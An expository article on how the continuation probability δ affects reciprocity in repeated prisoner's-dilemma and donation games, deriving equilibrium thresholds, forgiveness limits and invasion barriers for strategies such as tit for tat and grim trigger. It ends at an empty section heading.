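# Continuation probability and the stability of reciprocity in repeated interactions

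## Repeated games and the probability of another round

When two parties deal with each other more than once, each can reward or punish what the other did before. Game theorists and biologists call this direct reciprocity and study it with repeated games, which are models in which the same players face the same decision round after round and remember earlier rounds. Whether the prospect of reward or punishment influences the players depends on the continuation probability, δ (delta), which is the chance that another round will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry mentions an example from folk sociology, that people are more courteous in villages than in cities and tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones because they expect to be back.

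Raising δ usually helps reciprocity, though not always, and "helps" can mean at least four different things.

### One round

The simplest model of reciprocity is the donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, take as their starting point. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b. Paying is cooperating and not paying is defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoff looks like this:

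| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, because the defector avoids the cost. A player who cares only about their own payoff therefore defects, whatever they expect the other to do. The other player reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when each could have had 2 by cooperating.

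The donation game is one case of the prisoner's dilemma, which has four payoffs. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. In this donation game, T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. In a single round of any game with T > R > P > S, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get less from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

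The donation game also satisfies R + P = T + S, which means that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. Other prisoner's dilemmas lack this property, and some results for the donation game do not hold for them.

### How long the game lasts

Suppose the players now meet again with probability δ after every round. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, implemented this in the laboratory by having a participant roll a four-sided die in public after each round to determine whether play continued.

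The first round always happens. Round two happens with probability δ, round three with probability δ², and round n with probability δ^(n−1). The expected number of rounds is the sum of these probabilities, z = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …. Multiplying z by δ gives the same series without the leading 1, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1−δ).

| δ | Expected rounds | Chance of only one round | Chance of reaching round 10 |
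|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 39% |

The expected number of rounds rises faster as the continuation probability δ approaches 1. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 adds two rounds, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. The expected number of rounds remaining does not depend on how many have been played. At δ = 0.9, two players who have reached round seven can still expect ten rounds, counting the one they are about to play, just as they could at the start.

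### Discounting and normalized payoffs

The same δ can also describe a game that never ends, between players who care less about later rounds than about the present one. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times, and so on. A player who receives g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on then values the stream at g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …. A player whose game may stop at random gets the same sum as an expected payoff, since δ^(n−1) is the probability that round n takes place. Both players rank every plan in the same order, so any theorem about one game also holds for the other. When both effects are present, their factors multiply. For example, a 0.9 chance of another round and a weight of 0.8 on next-round payoffs give an effective δ of 0.72.

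The equivalence depends on an assumption about risk. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* examines how experimenters should pay people in games that end at random. Paying for every round reproduces the discounted sum if participants maximize expected utility and are risk-neutral. Paying for only the last round also works under other attitudes to risk, because round n is the last one with probability (1−δ)δ^(n−1), so the random ending already discounts later rounds.

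Random stopping also ties δ to the length of the game, and an experimenter may want to vary them separately. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compare the standard method with three that separate the two. Two of these begin with a fixed number of rounds with shrinking payoffs.

Total payoffs are awkward to compare across values of δ. In the donation game, permanent mutual cooperation totals 4 at δ = 0.5 and 20 at δ = 0.9, although each round yields 2 in both cases. Theorists therefore multiply the total by (1−δ), which is the same as dividing it by the expected number of rounds. This normalized payoff is 2 for permanent cooperation at any δ. A player who exploits a cooperator once and gets 0 in every later round has a total of 3. That normalizes to 1.5 at δ = 0.5 but only 0.3 at δ = 0.9, where the same gain is averaged over more expected rounds.

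The device works for any game. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) applies it to players who repeatedly propose and accept divisions of a sum. As δ approaches 1, the normalized payoff approaches the long-run average payoff per round. According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), evolutionary models commonly assume infinite repetition with no discounting, and results that depend on this assumption describe only the limiting case.

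### A known last round

A game with an expected length of ten rounds is very different from one with a fixed length of ten rounds. If both players know that the game stops after round ten, that round is a single donation game, and both defect whatever has happened before. In round nine they know that both will defect in the next round regardless, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same argument, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to round one. It does not apply at δ = 0.9, because the players never know that a round is the last.

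One objection to a constant continuation probability δ is that every real relationship has some last possible round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Kavka (1983) and Carroll, who observed that backward induction needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds. For example, a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve a customer more than about 10¹² times. A constant δ sets no such limit, so the model gives the shopkeeper and customer a tiny but positive chance of still trading in a thousand years.

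A more realistic δ would fall over time. If the players knew the whole schedule in advance, they could work out a date after which further rounds were too unlikely to restrain anyone, and cooperation would unravel from that date. According to the encyclopedia, this asks too much of people, because each would have to compute the date, believe that the other had computed it, believe that the other believed this, and so on. That seems right for shopkeepers, but constant δ is still a simplification, and a substantial one wherever both sides can see the end approaching.

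Backward induction does not always rule out cooperation. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that cooperation can survive until shortly before a known end if a player believes there is some probability that the other is a committed reciprocator. According to the encyclopedia, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. Dal Bó's fixed games lasted only two or four rounds, and players cooperated less in them than in random-ending games of the same expected length, starting in the first round.

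### The strategies

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. There are infinitely many strategies, but the literature mostly uses a handful. The table shows the moves each of these prescribes against a partner who plays C, D, C, D, C, C, where C is cooperate and D is defect.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves against C D C D C C |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D |
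| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C C D C D C |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for good | C C D D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after T or R, change it after P or S | C C D D C C |

In the last row, the partner's defection in round two leaves the win-stay, lose-shift player with S, so they switch to defecting. This earns them T in round three, a good payoff, so they keep defecting. In round four both players defect and the payoff is P, so the win-stay, lose-shift player switches back to cooperating.

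All five are memory-1 strategies, or have memory-1 versions, meaning that after the opening move, each choice depends only on what the two players did in the previous round. LaPorte and colleagues write such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible previous outcome: both cooperated, only the other defected, only oneself defected, both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). Reactive-1 strategies are memory-1 strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Tit for tat is reactive-1, but win-stay, lose-shift is not, because after the other player cooperates, it cooperates if it also cooperated (R) and defects if it defected (T).

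### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. When two grim-trigger players meet in the donation game at δ = 0.5, cooperating throughout is worth 4 in total to each. The best alternative, defecting from the first round on, is worth 3, so the pair is an equilibrium. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth only 2.67 and defection still 3, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

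Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any continuation probability δ, because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers their own payoff by 1 and doesn't change what the other does.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a player might still do better by not carrying out a threat if the occasion arose. Subgame perfection, which Selten defined in 1975, adds the requirement that the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that neither player intended to reach.

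Grim trigger, as the table defines it, fails this test, and Slantchev (2004) explains why in the lecture notes *Game Theory*. Suppose Ann defects once by mistake against Bob, who will then defect permanently. Ann's rule depends only on Bob's moves, and Bob has cooperated so far, so she cooperates in the next round and earns −1. She would do better to defect in that round and earn 0. If the rule is changed so that any defection, including one's own, triggers permanent defection, grim trigger passes when δ is high enough. This version is written (1, 0, 0, 0) in memory-1 notation.

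Tit for tat is harder to repair. If Bob defects once at δ = 0.9, Ann retaliates under the rule, the two then take turns defecting, and her total is about 11. If she let the defection pass, cooperation would resume and her total would be 20. In the game Slantchev analyses, tit for tat is subgame perfect at exactly one value of δ, and after a small change in the payoffs it is not subgame perfect at any value.

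### Four claims about a higher δ

The claim that a higher δ helps reciprocity may mean that a particular reciprocal strategy becomes an equilibrium, as grim trigger does somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5 in the example above, or that the set of payoffs players can reach in some equilibrium grows. In evolutionary work it usually means that reciprocators become more common in a population where successful strategies spread, and in experimental work that people cooperate more. These claims are easy to confuse, but a change in δ can affect each outcome differently.

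In the prisoner's dilemma from Dal Bó's experiment, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 enlarges the set of attainable payoffs without making grim trigger an equilibrium. The payoffs, in points, were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. At δ = 0.5, a player who defects on a cooperator and then faces permanent defection gets a normalized payoff of 67.5, against 65 for continuing to cooperate, so mutual cooperation cannot last. But the players can take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. The player who cooperates first gets a normalized 40, more than the 35 from permanent defection, so the threat of permanent defection keeps the arrangement going.

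Dal Bó cites a 1990 result by Abreu and colleagues that the attainable set cannot shrink as δ rises, provided the players have public randomization, a random signal that everyone sees and can use to coordinate. He notes that the result may fail without such a signal.

A strategy can also be an equilibrium and still fail to spread. In a typical evolutionary model, such as the one in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, individuals occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and are more likely to copy the role model's strategy if it earned more. A single tit-for-tat player among people who always defect loses 1 in the first round of each encounter and earns 0 afterwards, while the defectors earn 0 from one another in every round. The tit-for-tat player therefore does worse than the defectors even at δ = 0.9, where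 tit for tat is comfortably a Nash equilibrium.

Learning can undo an equilibrium even when both players start in it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies two learning agents who estimate whether cooperating or defecting pays better after each possible outcome of the previous round. When they rarely experiment, three pairings of identical strategies can be stable: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit for tat is unstable at any δ. Against a tit-for-tat partner in the donation game, cooperating costs c now and brings a better response later, and both the cost and the benefit are the same whatever happened last round. A learner therefore finds that one action is always better, and has no reason to switch between the two as tit for tat requires.

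In Dal Bó's sessions, the cooperation rate rose, as expected, from 9 percent in one-shot games to 38 percent at δ = 0.75. In an earlier experiment by Murnighan and Roth (1983), 18 percent of first moves were cooperative at δ = 0.105, 37 percent at 0.5, and only 29 percent at 0.895. Their participants played against the experimenter and did not earn money in proportion to their points, so the drop at 0.895 may be an artefact of the design. Nothing in the theory explains the drop, since a grim-trigger equilibrium that exists at 0.5 still exists at 0.895.

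## How likely continuation must be for each reciprocal strategy

A player who defects on a reciprocator always gains T − R in the first round, the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual cooperation, but earns less in later rounds. The size of that loss depends on the continuation probability δ and on how the reciprocator responds. A strategy's threshold is the lowest δ at which the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so neither of two players using the strategy has a reason to abandon it.

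### Grim trigger

Suppose both players use grim trigger and one of them considers defecting. In that round the defector gets T instead of R. The partner then defects in every later round, so the best the defector can do is to defect as well and collect P, where continued cooperation would have paid R. The expected loss is (R − P) times δ + δ² + δ³ + …, and that series adds up to δ/(1−δ). Defecting does not pay if

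T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1−δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The required continuation probability doesn't depend on the round in which the player first defects. Slantchev does the calculation for an arbitrary round, and the round number cancels out.

In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the threshold is c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1 it is 1/3, which is why two grim-trigger players were in equilibrium at δ = 0.5 but not at 0.25. At δ = 1/3 the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, and cooperating throughout is worth 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as exploiting the partner once. The threshold is 0.1 when a favour costs the giver a tenth of what it is worth to the recipient, and 0.9, or ten expected rounds, when it costs nine tenths.

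No strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger. A player who always defects gets at least P in each round, so no punishment can be worse than P forever, and grim trigger already imposes that. Below the grim-trigger threshold, players can at most sustain partial cooperation, such as the turn-taking that is possible at δ = 0.5 in Dal Bó's game, where the threshold is 35/65, or about 0.54.

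### Tit for tat

In each round, a tit-for-tat player is about to either cooperate or defect, so an opponent needs a plan only for these two situations. An opponent who cooperates whenever the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate never faces the second situation and earns R in every round. An opponent who defects instead can either defect again or cooperate when the tit-for-tat player is about to defect.

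A player who keeps defecting earns T, then P in every later round, the same as a defector against grim trigger, so the condition is again δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Or they can make up for the defection by cooperating in the next round while the partner retaliates. That costs them one payoff of S, after which the partner cooperates again. Over the two rounds they get T and S where they would have had R and R. This does not pay if T − R ≤ δ(R − S), or

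δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

A player who gains from this deviation once will gain from it again as soon as the partner returns to cooperating, so the player's payoffs alternate endlessly between T and S. Comparing that sequence with permanent R gives the same inequality.

Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium only if a player gains nothing by defecting forever or by alternating between defection and cooperation, so the continuation probability δ must reach the larger of two thresholds, (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game, T − P and R − S both equal b, so the two thresholds are equal and tit for tat has the same threshold as grim trigger, c/b.

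With payoffs T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, tit for tat deters permanent defection when the continuation probability δ is at least 1/2, but it deters alternating between defection and cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournament that made tit for tat famous. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how game theorists submitted strategies as programs, Axelrod played them all against each other, and tit for tat won. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation has a normalized payoff of 3, permanent defection 2.6, and alternation 3.125, so tit for tat deters someone who means to defect forever but not someone who means to defect every other round. In general, alternation is harder to deter than permanent defection whenever defecting gains more against a cooperator than against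 a defector (T − R > P − S).

Meeting these thresholds does not make the retaliation credible. Whether tit for tat's retaliation is credible is sensitive to δ, and Kalai, Samet and Stanford show in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* that this sensitivity is common to equilibria in reactive strategies generally. Even when the thresholds are met, people who always cooperate do just as well among tit-for-tat players and may gradually replace them.

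### Win-stay, lose-shift and punishments of fixed length

Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects once before going back to the rule. The partner, left with S, switches to defecting, while the defector got T and defects again. Both now receive P, so both switch to cooperating. The whole punishment is a single round of mutual defection, and the condition is T − R ≤ δ(R − P), or

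δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

The same condition applies to a player who defects permanently. A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates again after each round of mutual defection, so a permanent defector earns T, P, T, P and so on. Comparing these payoffs with those from mutual cooperation, two rounds at a time, gives the inequality above.

In the donation game, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is c/(b−c), which is 1/2 for b = 3 and c = 1. This is always higher than tit for tat's threshold of c/b. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates loses the partner's help for a round, worth b, and still gives up c to help the partner. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the defector also loses b but saves c by defecting in the punishment round, so the net loss is b − c.

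If b is 2c or less, the threshold is at least 1, so no continuation probability is high enough. The same is true of Axelrod's payoffs, where T − R and R − P are both 2, and of Dal Bó's game, where T − R is 35 and R − P is 30. In Slantchev's example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a single defection gives a normalized payoff of 2 + (1−δ)², while steady cooperation gives 2. The advantage of defecting shrinks as δ rises but disappears only at δ = 1.

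One remedy is to punish for longer. Slantchev analyses a strategy he calls limited retaliation, in which any defection sets off k rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again whatever happened in between. The defector loses R − P in each of the k rounds, so the condition is

δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(R−P),

with c/(b−c) on the right in the donation game. Setting k = 1 gives the condition for win-stay, lose-shift, and letting k grow without limit gives grim trigger's. The left-hand side can never reach k while δ is below 1, so a punishment works for some δ only if it lasts more than (T−R)/(R−P) rounds. With b = 1.5 and c = 1 that ratio is 2. Two rounds of punishment are then never enough, three rounds work from δ = 0.81 upwards, and grim trigger works from 0.67.

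The table gives the thresholds for the two sets of payoffs used so far.

| Strategy | Condition | In the donation game | b = 3, c = 1 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) | δ ≥ c/b | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tit for tat | δ ≥ the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S) | δ ≥ c/b | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Three rounds of punishment | δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P) | δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ c/(b−c) | 0.34 | 0.54 |
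| Two rounds of punishment | δ + δ² ≥ (T−R)/(R−P) | δ + δ² ≥ c/(b−c) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P) | δ ≥ c/(b−c) | 1/2 | 1 (never reached) |

A second round of punishment lowers the threshold a good deal, and a third lowers it a little more. Further rounds make little difference because, when δ is near the threshold, the interaction will probably end before the fourth round of punishment.

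### Mistakes and forgiveness

Judged by thresholds alone, grim trigger is the best choice, but the derivations above assume that players never make mistakes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) models players who occasionally make the opposite move from the one they intended. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ in only one of their four memory-1 entries, the one that governs play after mutual defection. After one slip, two grim-trigger players defect for good, while two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating again two rounds later.

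Tit for tat lies between them, since a slip sets off alternating retaliation. A common fix is generous tit for tat, which cooperates first, always cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after the other player has defected. The next table shows how a slip changes each player's expected total in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. One player defects by mistake in the first round, and neither makes another mistake. Without the slip, each player's expected total would be 20.

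| Both players use | Total for the one who slipped | Total for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger (own defections count) | 3 | −1 |
| Tit for tat | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.6 | 19.9 | 17.0 |

Generous tit for tat comes out best for both players, but q cannot be as high as one likes. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, derive the limit by considering one player who always defects among players who use generous tit for tat. The defector receives b in the first round, and in each later round with probability q. The normalized payoff is (1 − δ + δq)b, while the others earn b − c from one another. The defector does no better than they do if

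q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

Considering a single defection gives the same answer. Defecting once saves c now. With probability δ there is a next round, in which the partner cooperates with probability q instead of 1, so the expected loss is δ(1−q)b. In the donation game this trade-off is the same in every round, regardless of past play. When q is exactly at the limit, a player facing generous tit for tat gets the same total from any plan. When q is below it, cooperating in every round is the best plan.

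With q = 0 the condition reduces to δ ≥ c/b, tit for tat's threshold. Every bit of forgiveness has to come from a δ above that. For b = 3 and c = 1:

| δ | Largest q |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| close to 1 | 0.67 |

When the benefit of cooperation, b, is three times its cost, c, two people who expect to play two rounds together can forgive one defection in three and still keep cooperation stable. Two people who expect ten rounds, a continuation probability δ of 0.9, can forgive nearly two in three. Beyond that, a longer future raises the limit very little, because the probability of forgiving a defection, q, can never exceed 1 − c/b. Only a larger benefit or a smaller cost then makes much difference. With b = 10 and c = 1, the limit at δ = 0.9 is 0.89.

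Outside the donation game, both deviations that threaten tit for tat matter again. The largest forgiveness probability q that deters both is the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(δ(T−P)), which deters permanent defection, and 1 − (T−R)/(δ(R−S)), which deters defecting once and then returning to cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the second limit is smaller. It is 0 at δ = 2/3, about 0.26 at δ = 0.9, and never more than 1/3.

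All of these limits presuppose that people can tell which strategy pays better on average. Glynatsi and colleagues also consider learners who compare only the payoffs from the very last round each person played. A cooperator's last payoff is b − c. A lone defector's is b if the partner happened to cooperate in that round, which has probability 1 − δ + δq, and 0 otherwise. If learners tend to copy whoever has the higher number, cooperation holds only if the defector comes out ahead less than half the time, and so

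q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

Whatever the cost and benefit of cooperation, δ must be above 1/2, and q must be below 0.44 when δ = 0.9. The cost and benefit don't affect these thresholds because the derivation assumes strong selection, meaning that learners respond to which payoff is higher and not to how much higher it is.

The difference also appeared in simulations at δ = 0.999, where learners revised their strategies by imitation. Learners who used average payoffs cooperated 52 percent of the time when b was three times c, and 98 percent when it was ten times c. Those who used only the last payoff cooperated 37 and 51 percent of the time, respectively. Learners who remembered the last two or three payoffs cooperated nearly as often as those who used averages, so the stricter limit describes an extreme case.

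### Partner strategies and longer memory

A player who uses a partner strategy is never the first to defect, and two players who use the same one are in a Nash equilibrium. Grim trigger, tit for tat and the other strategies discussed here are partner strategies when δ is above their thresholds. Researchers have made a good deal of progress toward a complete list of partner strategies, nearly all of it for games without discounting.

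For memory-1 strategies in the donation game the list is short. Write p_CD for the probability that a player cooperates after they cooperated and the other defected, and likewise for the other outcomes, with the player's own move first. According to *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025), a partner must always cooperate after mutual cooperation and must satisfy

p_CD ≤ 1 − (c/(b−c)) × p_DD and p_CD ≤ 1 − (c/b) × p_DC.

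These conditions apply to players who take turns, but *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that, without errors, the same memory-1 strategies enforce cooperation when players move simultaneously. The more readily a player resumes cooperating after mutual defection, the less often they can cooperate after being exploited. For win-stay, lose-shift, which has p_CD = 0 and p_DD = 1, the first inequality becomes b ≥ 2c. For generous tit for tat, both inequalities reduce to q ≤ 1 − c/b, the limit derived above with δ set to 1.

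In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) extend the list to players who remember more than one round. They study reactive-n strategies, in which a player responds to the other's last n moves and ignores their own. They prove that one need not compare such a strategy with every possible alternative. If my partner looks only at my last n moves, I gain nothing by considering anything else or by randomizing. That leaves 16 alternatives to check for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3, and most of those are redundant.

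For n = 2 in the donation game, a player is a partner if and only if they always cooperate after two cooperative moves, cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b after two defections, and cooperate with an average probability of at most 1 − c/(2b) over the two mixed histories (a defection followed by cooperation, and the reverse). The condition on two defections deters a co-player who always defects, and the condition on mixed histories deters one who defects every other round. Over two rounds, a co-player who alternates pays c once and receives b in each round with a probability that depends on the history. Their expected total must not exceed the 2(b − c) they would get if both players cooperated in both rounds.

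Tit for two tats, in which a player defects only after two defections in a row, fails the test against an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating, whatever the continuation probability δ. The player always cooperates after a single defection, so the opponent can exploit them every other round without being punished. Two tits for tat, in which a player cooperates only if the other cooperated in both of the last two rounds, passes easily.

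The conditions for n = 3 are longer because there are five deviations to deter instead of two, but they simplify if players only count defections and ignore their order. For these counting strategies, each defection in memory lowers the highest permitted probability of cooperating by c/(nb), for any n. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 2, a player may cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. With n = 3, the limits are 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three.

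They also found that when mistakes are vanishingly rare, nearly all the partner strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that any deviation gains at most a negligible amount. They proved that a smaller family of strategies sustains cooperation when players err at a fixed rate. For n = 1, this family contains only generous tit for tat. Other strategies may also sustain cooperation at a fixed error rate, but this remains an open question.

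These results apply only when δ = 1. Players in the model maximize their average payoff per round over infinitely many rounds, so a punishment next round and one five rounds away count equally. When the game may end, later punishments count less, and a strategy that only just deters defection in an endless game no longer does so. Take the counting strategy with n = 2 from above, in which a player cooperates with probability 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two, and let δ be 0.9. A single defection raises the player's payoff by 1 in that round. It lowers the partner's probability of cooperating by 1/6 in each of the next two rounds, for an expected loss of 3 × 1/6 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.86, so the player gains by defecting.

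For strategies like this one, in which each remembered defection lowers the probability by the same amount d, the correction is easy to work out, since a defection has the same effect on later payoffs whatever else the two have done. The condition is

d ≥ c / (b(δ + δ² + … + δ^n)).

At δ = 1 the right-hand side is c/(nb), which is the paper's result. For n = 1 the condition is again the limit on generous tit for tat. At δ = 0.9 the player in the example must lower the probability by 0.195 for each defection, compared with 0.167 at δ = 1.

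The correction also produces a threshold for δ. After n defections the probability cannot fall below 0, so d is at most 1/n. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who spreads the punishment evenly over two rounds therefore needs δ ≥ 0.46, and one who spreads it over three needs δ ≥ 0.54, while tit for tat needs only δ ≥ 1/3. A short game may end before a slow punishment has been delivered in full. This fits the simulations in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), in which strategies with longer memory became more effective as δ rose, though the paper gives a slightly different explanation, that brief encounters leave too little history for a long memory to use. No such list of conditions for δ below 1 exists yet for the full set of partner strategies with longer memory, including those in which the order of defections matters.

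## How many reciprocators are needed, and whether they can be displaced

A strategy's threshold shows only whether reciprocity can be sustained once the whole population consists of reciprocators. Reciprocators must also start out numerous enough to spread that far, and they may later be displaced, depending on which other strategies appear.

### The invasion barrier

Suppose a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and players who always defect, and they meet at random. The table shows a player's expected total from one repeated donation game.

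| | Partner uses tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | (b−c)/(1−δ) | −c |
| **Always defect** | b | 0 |

If a share x of the population uses tit for tat, those players average x(b−c)/(1−δ) − (1−x)c, and the defectors average xb. The two averages are equal when

x(b−c) × δ/(1−δ) = c,

which gives

x* = c(1−δ)/(δ(b−c)).

This share is the invasion barrier. Tit for tat spreads if its share is above the barrier, because it then earns more than always defect, and dies out if its share is below. The barrier is inversely proportional to δ/(1−δ), the expected number of rounds after the first, so doubling that number halves the barrier. With b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier is 100 percent at tit for tat's threshold of δ = 1/3, 50 percent at δ = 0.5, and about 6 percent, or one person in eighteen, at δ = 0.9.

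Grim trigger has the same barrier because it responds to a permanent defector in the same way. More forgiving strategies have higher barriers. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates with defectors, and its barrier is the formula above with δ(1−q) in place of δ, where q is again the probability of forgiving a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a permanent defector every other round, so its barrier is c/(δ(b−c)). The next table compares these strategies for b = 3 and c = 1.

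| Strategy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, grim trigger | 50% | 17% | 6% | 0% |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.3 | 93% | 45% | 29% | 21% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 67% | 56% | 50% |

As δ rises, tit for tat's barrier, the share of the population it must reach to displace defectors, falls almost to zero. Defectors can keep out win-stay, lose-shift players at any δ unless those players arrive as a majority. For generous tit for tat, which forgives a defection with probability q, the barrier reaches 100 percent when q is at the highest level that still deters defection. The strategies that recover best from mistakes are therefore poorly placed to displace defectors. Experimenters also use tit for tat's barrier to predict when people in the laboratory will cooperate.

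### Starting from a single reciprocator

A single tit-for-tat player in an infinitely large population is always below the frequency the strategy needs to spread, but in a finite population a few lucky reproductions can carry it past that barrier. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) models a population of constant size N. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. A single mutant whose strategy makes no difference to fitness takes over the population with probability 1/N. Selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defectors if a single tit-for-tat player takes over with a probability greater than 1/N.

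When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness and the population is large, selection favours tit for tat if its invasion barrier is below one third. This one-third rule amounts to comparing the two strategies' average payoffs in a population where a third of the players use tit for tat. In the donation game the rule becomes

δ > 3c/(b+2c),

which is 0.6 for b = 3 and c = 1, or two and a half expected rounds. At a δ between 1/3, tit for tat's threshold, and 0.6, the strategy can persist once established, but selection works against its replacing the defectors.

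Small populations need longer interactions, because a player who helps one of very few competitors gives up a noticeable part of their own relative standing. With b = 3 and c = 1, Nowak and colleagues' condition gives these minimums:

| Population size | Expected rounds needed | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| Very large | 2.5 | 0.60 |

The advantage is modest when selection is weak. In a population of ten where the game accounts for 1 percent of fitness, their formula gives a single tit-for-tat player a 9.7 percent chance of taking over at δ = 0.5 and an 11.7 percent chance at δ = 0.9. A mutant with no effect on fitness has a 10 percent chance.

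With stronger selection, tit-for-tat also has trouble taking over large populations. The first few tit-for-tat players earn less than the defectors around them, so they need luck to reach 6 percent of the population, and they need more of it among 10,000 people than among 100. If the strength of selection stays fixed while the population grows, the chance of a takeover tends to zero. Nowak and colleagues conclude that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

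### Neutral mutants

Once everyone uses tit for tat, nobody retaliates, so a player who always cooperates does just as well. Such a player is a neutral mutant, meaning that their strategy differs from the resident strategy only in situations that do not arise. Selection neither favours nor opposes neutral mutants, so their share of the population drifts by chance.

Bendor and Swistak (1998), in *Evolutionary Equilibria*, suggest that imitation may constantly produce neutral mutants. People who copy a successful neighbour see the neighbour's moves but not the rule behind them. Among tit-for-tat players, a newcomer sees only cooperation, which fits tit for tat, always cooperate, tit for two tats and infinitely many other rules. A newcomer who guesses the wrong rule becomes a neutral mutant without anyone noticing.

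The drift matters because it can remove the threat that kept defectors out. Suppose a share m of the population has come to cooperate unconditionally and the rest still use tit for tat. A single defector collects b in every round from the first group and only once from the second, and does better than the cooperators as soon as

m > 1 − c/(δb).

The right-hand side is also the highest forgiveness probability q at which generous tit for tat can resist permanent defectors, since a permanent defector earns the same expected payoff whether a share m of the population forgives every defection or everyone forgives with probability m. In a finite population, drift will eventually carry the share of unconditional cooperators past this limit.

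### Every equilibrium has a way out

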